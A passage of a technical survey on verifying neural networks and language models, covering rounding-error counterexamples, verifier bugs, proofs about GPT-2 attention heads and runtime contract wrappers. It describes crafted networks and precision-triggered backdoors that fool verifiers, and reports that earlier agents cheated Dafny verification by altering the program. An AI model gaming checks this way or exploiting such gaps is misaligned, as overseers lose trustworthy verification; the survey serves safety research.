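A neuron may add up hundreds of products, so its output can depend slightly on the order in which the chip adds them.

Rounding can break a contract that holds for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less computation. Over the real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number just above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as just below 16. The chip rounds this sum up, and the larger denominator lowers the result.

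An error this small matters only when the output is very close to the contract's limit, but people can search for inputs that bring the output that close.

### Proofs that fail under rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to violate a proved local robustness contract. They took an image for which a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had proved the contract, and dimmed the image until the verifier could only just prove the contract. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the label, and made tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors changed the label.

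They tried 32 pictures from each of two data sets, with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced a counterexample to a contract that MIPVerify had reported as proved, and each of the five implementations produced at least one. The worst affected was the implementation using the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors. It failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 pictures.

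CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to fool. It proved the contract for 29 of the 32 original digit pictures but for none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds require a bigger margin. Jia and Rinard could still fool it by choosing the network's weights themselves. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier calculates.

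Murray (2026) attacked a verifier that ought to be safer in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Tobler and colleagues had formally verified the verifier's code, and it calculates with exact fractions. To prove that no input within distance ε of the original gets a different label, it checks that the top score exceeds every other score by more than L × ε, where L limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change. L is usually an overestimate, so the spare margin might have absorbed the model's rounding errors.

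Murray found counterexamples for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances Tobler and colleagues used, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among ordinary images found no counterexamples.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors that the cancellation doesn't remove. Accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the allowed distance that the network labels differently. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, failed.

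So rounding seems unlikely to invalidate a robustness proof for an honestly trained 32-bit network on ordinary images. But a verifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish such a network from one that a supplier has altered.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Increasing L wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's method instead calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region, and requires that much extra margin. Developers can reduce this extra margin before release by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the rounding errors. The table shows the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and that the method also proves robust.

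| Images | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With measured rounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

With the allowance, the method certifies exactly the same images as before in 64-bit arithmetic, but none in 16-bit arithmetic. It also certifies nothing for the altered networks at the usual distances. Murray proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python implementation issues the certificates.

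Few other tools account for rounding. Ladner and colleagues list PyRAT as doing so when PyRAT runs on a CPU. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou all assume real arithmetic. The crosswind theorem relies on Marabou, so it applies to a controller that computes without rounding.

### From the trained model to the running program

Developers train a network in a library such as PyTorch, then usually convert it to a common file format, ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. Most verification papers assume that a proof about the converted network also holds for the original.

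The ONNX file doesn't fully determine what the network computes either. The format has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of each operation. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in most image networks, in one sentence, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other details it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and TensorFlow. A working group has begun to define a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

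Even with perfect definitions, the software that runs the file would still have choices to make:

- ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions, and parallel processors may use a different order each time.
- The software may pick a convolution algorithm according to the workload. Winograd is one of the options.
- It may merge neighbouring layers to save time, which changes the intermediate rounding.
- Functions such as the exponential come from mathematical libraries, which round differently.

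These differences can add up. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Pham and colleagues, who repeated one training run on different platforms and got accuracies that differed by 2.9 per cent. Attackers could also exploit the differences. Murray mentions backdoors triggered by a particular order of addition or level of precision, so a network that behaves well on the verifier's machine could misbehave on the customer's.

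Developers often reduce a network's precision before deployment to save memory and power. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers have only 8 significant binary digits. A weight of −1.03 rounds to −1.03125, which changes its product with an input of 100 by 0.125. The converted network computes a different function, so the proof about the original network doesn't cover it.

### Errors in the verifier

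A verifier is a complicated program, often with heavy optimisation for graphics processors, and a bug can make it report a false contract as proved. Ladner and colleagues counted the "incorrect results (or missing CE)" in the main track of the 2026 competition, where CE stands for counterexample. Five of the 13 tools had none. These are the counts for the other eight:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Problems solved |
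|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The count combines two kinds of error. The more dangerous is a false proof, which can lead people to trust an unsafe model. The other is a claimed violation without a valid counterexample, which the organisers can detect by running the network. Agate, an early-stage tool by a single developer, had a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which made them invalid. It solved 254 problems, all by proving that the property held. Its 955 errors therefore probably include few false proofs, if any. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error for NeuralSAT and nnenum, two established tools.

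The count can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as unsound, has only two recorded errors. A low count may mean that a tool is reliable, or that nobody found the counterexamples it missed.

To catch such errors, the competition includes benchmarks with known answers. One of them, SoundnessBench, grew out of the networks in which Zhou and colleagues hid counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every contract in the 2025 version was false, so a verifier that reported a proof probably had a bug. The 2026 version has 60 contracts for two networks, and its designers planted counterexamples for some of them. The networks built from 3-SAT puzzles serve the same purpose, because their designer knew which puzzles had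 solutions.

Verifiers can also include a test for their own bugs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has calculated, since even one result outside them means the verifier has a bug.

### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Until 2026, the competition allowed a tolerance under which two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original contract and the other about a slightly looser version.

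Inputs no longer get any tolerance, but outputs still do. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and compare the output with the postcondition:

- If the output breaks the postcondition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output misses breaking it by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

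Suppose a contract requires an output below 1.25. An output of 1.25003 violates it. An output of 1.24995 satisfies it but still counts as a counterexample because it falls within the tolerance, which allows for the possibility that the tool calculated 1.25001 on its own machine. One tool can then earn full points for a counterexample and another for a proof of the same contract.

Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from the exact value that most verifiers analyze. Using a fixed software version makes the verdict repeatable, but it can't show what the network would do on another machine.

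### Checking the proof with a separate program

A large verifier can output a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof needs a longer record.

Take the small network from earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the contract f ≥ 0. A certificate could have two cases:

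- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = 2x₂, so a counterexample needs 2x₂ < 0. Multiplying the precondition x₂ ≥ 0 by 2 gives 2x₂ ≥ 0, which is a contradiction.
- If x₁ < x₂, then f = x₁ + x₂, so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ < 0. Adding the preconditions x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, again a contradiction.

The certificate lists the cases and the multiplier for each inequality. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole domain and that the arithmetic is correct. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers.

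Marabou can produce certificates based on this kind of contradiction. Their main drawback is size, because a proof with a million cases needs a certificate with a million entries. Researchers don't expect any format to avoid this for every contract, because such a format would also give a short proof for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula.

The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors. The Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this makes it slower. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal. Certificates would protect users from bugs in the verifier but not from the implementation gap, because a certificate covers only the network and arithmetic it describes.

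### Verifying the code itself

Engineers could close more of the gap by verifying the program that runs in deployment. General-purpose software verifiers already analyse C code, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

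On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one for 3 per cent and none for the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for these functions barely helped. The tools may improve, since the programs are now part of the annual competition for software verifiers. An earlier version of this collection of programs led to large gains for most tools between 2023 and 2024.

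### Networks that use whole numbers

Developers can also avoid rounding differences by converting a network's weights and intermediate values to whole numbers, usually of 8 bits, a process called quantisation. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided that no total is too large for the chip to store.

Jia and Rinard describe a version that still works on floating-point hardware. Suppose every weight and every intermediate value is a multiple of 1/16. Each product, and any sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's total error is always below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, so all machines that meet this error limit get the same result.

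Quantisation can reduce accuracy, especially with very few bits. It also requires different verification methods, because most verifiers assume continuous values and quantised networks use whole numbers. The traffic-sign networks that no tool in the 2026 competition could handle are an extreme case.

### When the model changes

Developers often retrain a network after deployment, and even a small change to its weights can break a contract. The "and" neuron from earlier met its contract with no margin, because its sum, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.9, is exactly 0 when both inputs are 0.9. If retraining changes the 0.9 in the formula to 0.901, the sum for those inputs becomes −0.001 and the output changes from 1 to 0.

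A proof therefore applies to one exact file, which is why Daggitt and colleagues have Vehicle store a hash of it.

An update to ONNX Runtime, a new graphics processor or a different way of rescaling the camera image can change the output without changing the file or its hash. For verifiers that account for rounding, Jia and Rinard recommend stating the requirements for the software that runs the network. Engineers would then have to record the software version, settings and hardware along with the hash, and recheck them all after an update.

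Engineers may not always have to repeat the whole proof. Murray mentions differential verification, which proves a limit on how far the outputs of a network and a compressed copy can differ over a region. The crosswind contract requires |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| to stay below 1.25. If a verifier had proved a limit of 1.2 for the old controller, they would only need to prove that the new controller's output differs from the old one's by less than 0.05 everywhere in the same domain. Existing tools for this also assume real arithmetic, so engineers would still have to set aside part of the margin for rounding.

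## What can be proved about a language model?

Some contracts hold for a language model on every possible prompt. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. At many points in the network, a step called layer normalisation shifts and rescales the list so that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 768. If one of the numbers is z, the other 767 add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/767. Then

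z² + z²/767 ≤ 768,

which means that z lies between −√767 and √767, or about ±27.7. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this bound in their proofs. It holds for any text in any language but, like the digit classifier's type, it was already true before training.

Contracts about what the model writes are much harder to prove because prompts vary in length, attention multiplies computed values together, and the reply is sampled at random. People also usually want a postcondition about the reply's meaning, which no formula captures.

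### Attention

For each token, an attention head computes a score for every token it can attend to. The score is a sum of products, each multiplying a number from one token by a number from the other. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of a further set of values.

Interval bounds can be much too wide for a product whose factors depend on each other. Suppose the two factors are 1 + e and 1 − e, where e lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − e², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval bounds treat the factors as unrelated and give a range of 0.81 to 1.21, which is 40 times too wide. Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which keep terms such as e² and so represent the product exactly.

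Softmax loses precision in a similar way. In one of their examples, a verifier shows that a head's weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact bounds for this step from a range for each score.

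A longer prompt adds terms to every average, so a proof for prompts of eight tokens doesn't cover prompts of nine. An average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, which gives a bound that holds at any length, but this bound is usually too loose to prove anything useful. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) looks for tighter bounds that hold at any length in models that process text through a recurrence.

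### Sampled replies

A contract is hard to prove when the reply is random, even for a single prompt. A program can calculate the exact probability of any given reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and it could then add up the probabilities of all the replies that violate the postcondition. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking, which explores the possible outcomes of a random process.

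The tree of possible replies grows too fast for this method to cover long replies. Suppose the program follows only the ten most likely tokens at each step, and these always have a combined probability of 99 per cent. After 100 tokens, the tree has 10¹⁰⁰ branches but covers only 37 per cent of the probability, so the proof would not apply to the other 63 per cent.

Testers can sample replies instead, as Angell and colleagues did for harmful requests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing work on rare failures gives no guarantee of accuracy, including the estimates from sampled prompts by Wu and Hilton and by Jones and colleagues. It proposes bounds with such a guarantee.

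### Regions that contain only one text

For a language model, the equivalent of a small region around one image is a region around the embeddings of one prompt, in which every number may change by up to ε. The region around a photograph contains a vast number of other possible photographs, but most points in the region around a prompt correspond to no actual text, because each token has one fixed list of numbers and most lists belong to no token.

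Zhang and colleagues found that, with ε between 0.001 and 0.002, their regions extend 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest input with one token replaced. Changing a single token therefore moves the input at least 14 times as far as the region extends, so only one of the region's infinitely many points, the original prompt, corresponds to a text. If the contract is that the most likely next token stays the same, the proof covers no prompt that the tester hasn't already run.

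A useful region has to contain other sentences. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds one from synonyms. For each word, it takes the embeddings of the word's synonyms and draws the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If each of ten words has five options, the combined region contains 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sentences. Like the boxes in safeNLP, the region also contains points that no sentence produces, and one of these may make the proof fail. Rewordings that change the order or number of words are usually outside it.

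Larger regions also make proofs harder. Zhang and colleagues built regions from five paraphrases of equal length. These were up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual regions. Using BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they checked whether each of the first layer's two attention heads attends most to the same token throughout a region. On the usual regions, the method certified both heads in almost every case. On the paraphrase regions, the certified share fell to 43–57 per cent for one head and 0–57 per cent for the other.

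*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) studies the mismatch between embedding regions and the sentences they represent in text classifiers. This mismatch also affects fairness contracts, such as those that *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) certifies with zonotopes over sets of embeddings.

### Proofs based on an explanation of the network

Another way to cover many prompts is to work out how the network does its task and use that explanation in the proof. The search for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with a single attention layer trained to return the largest of K numbers.

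If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, a tester can run all 16.8 million inputs, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. If researchers find that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can bound how much more weight the network gives to one number than to another, for each pair. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs, and the same bounds apply to many inputs.

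Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy and found some evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs. The proofs cover a whole model and every input in its domain, but a proof that the model is right on at least 90 per cent of inputs, for example, doesn't guarantee its answer to any particular input.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts each change a score by at most 0.1. If the changes were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, their total would typically be about 0.3. A proof has to allow for all ten pushing the same way, for a total of 1. These allowances grow as they pass through the network. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical one, but that would give up the universal guarantee. Their networks also lacked layer normalisation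 and the feedforward layers found in language models.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved contracts for part of a GPT-2-sized model on the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani first had to replace softmax and the network's other curved activation function with piecewise-linear functions, and remove layer normalisation. With these changes, the average loss on web text was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Somani also replaced some attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position.

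Retraining a smaller model after this last change had restored its performance, but the model had learned to bypass the program. Somani therefore trained only the parts of the large model that carry information into and out of the programs, and froze all the other weights.

The final circuit has three connections. With every other connection switched off, it prefers the correct quote mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Since the list is finite, running the circuit on each prompt would establish the same thing, apart from rounding errors. The proof adds a guarantee about infinitely many small changes to the numbers just before the output. Let m be the correct mark's lead over the other one, and let u and u′ be the lists of output weights for the two marks. If each number changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε × (the sum of |uᵢ − u′ᵢ|). The choice is therefore stable exactly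 when

m > ε × (|u₁ − u′₁| + |u₂ − u′₂| + …).

All 1,280 prompts passed with ε = 0.01, and the weakest would have passed with any ε below about 0.015. But this region is at the end of the network, so it doesn't represent changes to the prompt.

The contract compares only the two quote marks, so it would still hold if the model preferred some third token to both. It also covers only the list, and Somani reports a counterexample outside it. A nearly identical task, choosing between square and curly brackets, needed all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

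### Attention heads in the original GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues left GPT-2 unchanged and proved narrower claims about it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and others had identified two heads in the first layer (layer 0) that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences in which a name appears twice and asked whether each head's most-attended token stays the same throughout a small region around each sentence.

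For one head, they proved this for all 60 sentences at ε = 0.0005, for 57 at 0.001 and for none at 0.002. For the other head, they proved it for only one sentence even at 0.0005. Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in stability, at least under changes to the embeddings too small to represent a different word.

They also tested deeper layers and the complete model. The search in the last column looks for a change within the region that breaks the contract, so it gives an upper limit on the share of cases in which the contract holds.

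| What must stay the same | ε | Certified | No change found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended token, GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Most-attended token, GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Most-attended token, GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Next token among the 20 leading candidates, GPT-2 | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |

The last row covers the complete model, for which 45 of 50 inputs passed. Only 20 passed when the leading token was compared with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each of its inputs took about 45 minutes. The layer 1 tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

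Beyond layer 0, these certificates are not quite proofs. The method approximates the earlier layers with a linear function and requires a limit on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit from samples and apply a safety factor (2 for the complete GPT-2), but the samples can miss the worst point. They also derived a limit that requires no sampling, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate. They found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny.

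### Whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers often explain a large model through a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate one part of it. Only a few of the stand-in's many neurons are active at a time, and people label each neuron by the inputs that activate it. Ladner and Althoff give an example of a request for which the active neurons' labels concern growing a pathogen. After someone swaps synonyms into the request, the labels concern workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

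They tried to prove that a stand-in stays close to the part it imitates. The contract is that for every point h in a region, each output of the stand-in is within δ of the corresponding output of the original. A verifier can check this by treating the two as one network that outputs their difference. For one type of stand-in at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved the contract with a δ below 1. That is still a large error, since rewording a sentence changes GPT-2's internal values by similar amounts. The errors were larger in later layers, and searches for bad inputs confirmed that this was not only because the verifier's bounds were loose.

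Retraining a stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced the proved limit at layer 6 by about 90 per cent. Even then, the verifier could prove that a neuron would stay in the top 20 after a rewording for only two or three of the 20 most active neurons.

Each of these proofs covers one part of the model and a region near one sentence. Ladner and Althoff couldn't carry the region of synonyms through the whole network because the bounds became too loose. Instead, they ran the model on sample rewordings, recorded the values that reached each layer, and drew a region around them. That region isn't guaranteed to cover every combination of synonyms.

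One proposal is to close this gap with the same logic as Hoare's rule of composition. A verifier would prove that the outputs of each block of layers lie within the region assumed for the next block. If this held for every block, the individual proofs would combine into one about the whole model. So far the regions are too small to contain these outputs. At layer 6, for example, the region would need to be about five times larger.

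### Weighted automata

Proofs about regions start from one prompt, whereas Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to reason about a whole set of prompts by translating the model into a weighted automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states, in which each token triggers a move between states and multiplies a running total by a weight. Algorithms already exist for checking such machines against a regular language, a set of texts that match a pattern. For example, the texts that match "one or more digits followed by a question mark" form a regular language with infinitely many members. The precondition must have a symbolic form of this kind, so "any polite request" wouldn't qualify.

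The translation relies on the fact that attention can be computed as a running average. If the tokens so far have a total weight of 1 and an average value of 10, and the next token has weight 3 and value 20, the new total is 4 and the new average is (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. Agarwal and colleagues use this to turn one attention step into a recurrent network. Their formula divides by the total weight one time too many, which is easy to correct. A more serious restriction is that the weights depend on the last token, so the calculation can't begin until that token is known.

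The next step is to approximate the recurrent network with an automaton by filling a table with the network's output for every beginning and every ending of up to θ tokens, then looking for a small number of patterns that reproduce the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, the table already has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The guarantee covers individual texts only up to length θ, so it can't cover an infinite set of prompts unless the longer ones are rare enough to ignore.

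The proposal applies to a model with one attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real transformer. They also describe a test that uses only samples of a model's output to check whether the output distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, so ten-token texts with a realistic vocabulary would require more than 10⁴⁰ samples.

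### Scale or specification

Researchers who expect proofs to reach large language models can point to rapid progress. On layer 1 of GPT-2, the linear relaxation method CROWN certified 0.2 per cent of cases, while Zhang and colleagues' method certified 47.9 per cent. Developers can also design models for verification. Somani's changes to the architecture increased loss by only about 2 per cent before the programs were added.

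AI is also speeding up the work. Developers used it to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and Althoff used it to write their mathematical proofs in Lean, which checked them.

According to *Vertex-Softmax*, existing guarantees for large language models cover the software around the model, or samples of prompts, tests or recorded actions, but not the model's worst-case behavior. Agarwal and colleagues expect any automata-based method to face the same exponential growth as theirs.

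Even a verifier that could instantly settle any contract for any network would need each contract written as a formula. It could check whether a model closes quotations correctly on every prompt that fits in its context window, but it could not check whether the model ever gives dangerous advice until the user wrote a formula for dangerous advice. All the proofs above concern things that are easy to define, such as the largest of several numbers, a matching quote mark or the most-attended token.

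A trained classifier could stand in for the missing formula. The contract would then require that, for every prompt, the classifier flags the reply with probability at most δ. As with the pedestrian detector, a dangerous reply that the classifier missed would not count as a violation. An AI system could also draft a longer and more careful specification, but people would still have to judge whether it captured what they meant by "dangerous".

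A simple property used in place of a full specification can require the wrong thing. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next token in 21 per cent of cases, which they take as a sign of fragility. Some of these changes may be harmless, though, because a sentence often has several good continuations. A contract that forbids all such changes would reject models that write well.

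For matching brackets or valid arithmetic, people can already write the postcondition, so the harder part is proving it, and better verifiers would help. For most of what people want from a language model's replies, someone would first have to say precisely what to prove.

The contracts that are easiest to write down are also often the easiest to check while the program runs. A few lines of code can test whether a reply has matching brackets, which takes far less work than proving that every reply will. A proof would still be better where a rejected reply would be unacceptable. It could also cover contracts that relate several replies, such as a requirement that two applicants who differ only in name get the same decision.

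## How are contracts enforced around a language model?

A program can guarantee a postcondition for a language model's replies without proving anything about the model. This takes a postcondition Q that ordinary code can test, and an ordinary function d, the fallback, whose output always satisfies Q. The programmer replaces the model with a new function g, which handles an input x as follows:

1. Run the model to get a reply y.
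2. Test whether Q(x, y) holds.
3. If it does, return y. If not, return d(x).

For every x, g returns either a reply that passed the test or the fallback's output, and both satisfy Q. This argument doesn't depend on the model's weights, its training or the random draw of tokens, so it holds for any model, even one with an undetectable backdoor. It does depend on the surrounding code, where the test must never accept a reply that violates Q and must always finish. The model's run must also finish, which a time limit can ensure. A test that sometimes rejects a reply that satisfies Q makes g less useful but doesn't affect the guarantee.

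For the car in a crosswind, the safety proof needs a controller whose output u satisfies |u + 2x − y| < 1.25, where x is here the current sensor reading and y the previous one. A wrapper can test this inequality at every step and, if the network's output fails, use y − 2x instead, which always satisfies it. The wrapped controller then meets the contract with any network inside it, even an untrained one. The proof that the car stays on the road therefore applies without a neural network verifier, provided the test leaves a small margin for rounding.

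Few tasks for language models have such a good fallback, because people need a model only when ordinary code can't write a satisfactory answer to every question.

### Proofs about programs that call models

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction inside larger programs. One language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The program calls other models, each through a wrapper with its own contract and fallback. Dafny proves that the whole program meets the user's specification, relying only on the wrappers' contracts.

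Because this proof holds for all possible weights, developers can train the models further without repeating it, whereas a proof about a network itself covers only one set of weights. Further training can make the models pass their checks more often, so the program uses its fallbacks less.

One task was to add annotations to a Dafny program so that Dafny could verify it. Earlier agents had sometimes cheated by changing the program itself. The contract therefore requires the original code to stay the same, which can be tested by comparing the two programs' syntax. Banerjee and colleagues report success on 97.0 per cent of these problems, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best alternative, and no violations on any of their four tasks. But returning the program unchanged would also satisfy this contract without accomplishing anything. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that met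 their specifications did very badly at the actual task.

### The cost of a fallback

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies fail the test, and the program tries three times before using the fallback. If every prompt has the same 10 per cent failure rate, the program uses the fallback for one prompt in 1,000. If instead the model always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, retrying doesn't help, and the program uses the fallback for one prompt in ten.

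The postcondition also has to be weak enough that a fallback answer can satisfy it. A program that extracts the date from an invoice can require that the date appear in the invoice's text. Some invoices have no date, so the contract must also allow the answer "not found", and the calling code must handle it.

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), the contract allows an agent to withhold a conclusion when evidence is missing, pass the decision to a person, or ask the user to clarify the request. The method also distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. If a database doesn't respond, for example, the agent must not assume that a facility has zero capacity.

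Some systems can return output that might violate the contract instead of refusing to answer. In *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025), the contract layer sends a reply that fails a check back to the model with the error message for correction. If the retries run out, the developer can choose to return either a safe default of the right type or the model's unchecked output. With the second option, callers can't rely on the contract, because any reply they receive might be unchecked.

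### When the check is another model

Code can test whether a date appears in an invoice, but not whether a summary is fair or advice is safe. Developers often use a second model to judge these qualities. The argument for g still holds, but it now proves only that the second model accepted the reply, and that model may be wrong.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) distinguishes deterministic contracts from empirical ones. Code checks a deterministic contract exhaustively, so every accepted output has the specified property. An empirical contract can catch some bad outputs, but it doesn't prove that the outputs it accepts are correct.

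An imperfect judge can still reduce violations. Suppose 5 per cent of replies violate Q, and the judge misses a tenth of those and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. About 0.5 per cent of the accepted replies then violate Q. But retries can undo this benefit. If every reply to a prompt violates Q, a judge that independently misses one violation in ten has a 41 per cent chance of accepting a bad reply within five tries, whereas a correct test would reject all five.

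Developers can sometimes redesign a task so that code can check more of it. In Bhat's system, one component expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary, and a trained model chooses which terms to expand. Code then checks that all the original text remains in the same order and that every insertion is a dictionary entry. These checks prevent the model from dropping text or inventing expansions, but it can still choose the wrong terms to expand.

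Song combines the two kinds of check and requires a reply to pass both. If the judging model can't reach a verdict on a safety rule, that counts as a failure. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and reports no controlled experiment.

### Constrained decoding

A wrapper discards an invalid reply after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing one in the first place. A common use is for replies in JSON, a text format for structured data, where a schema lists the required fields and their types. The program builds the reply one token at a time:

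1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program draws a token.
3. It checks whether the text so far, followed by this token, could still become a valid document.
4. If so, it adds the token and returns to step 1. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.

The program accepts the token that ends the reply only if the text is valid and complete. Suppose the schema requires one field, `approved`, whose value is true or false. After the model writes `{"approved":`, the program can accept `true` or `false` but not `probably`.

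Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, state the check in step 3 with a prefix language. If L is the set of valid texts, then

Lᵖ = {s : there is an s′ for which s followed by s′ is in L}.

The text starts in Lᵖ, every accepted token keeps it there, and the reply can end only when the text is in L. Every finished reply is therefore valid. But if the program stops the model at a length limit, the text may be incomplete and invalid.

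Constrained decoding can also change which valid replies are likely. Suppose a model starts its reply with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent. Only 1 per cent of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. If a program discards invalid replies and samples again, 0.9 per cent of samples are valid replies that start with A, and 10 per cent are valid replies that start with B, so about 8 per cent of the replies it returns start with A. With constrained decoding, 90 per cent start with A, because the program allows A at the first step and then restricts the model to the rare valid continuations.

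Banerjee and colleagues cite this distortion as a reason to check complete replies instead. Their method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models that a developer can only query from outside. On maths problems that ask for a symbolic expression, their agent got 66.0 per cent right, while the best constrained-decoding method got 44.7 per cent. The agent had other advantages, such as a planning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distortion.

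### Types for generated code

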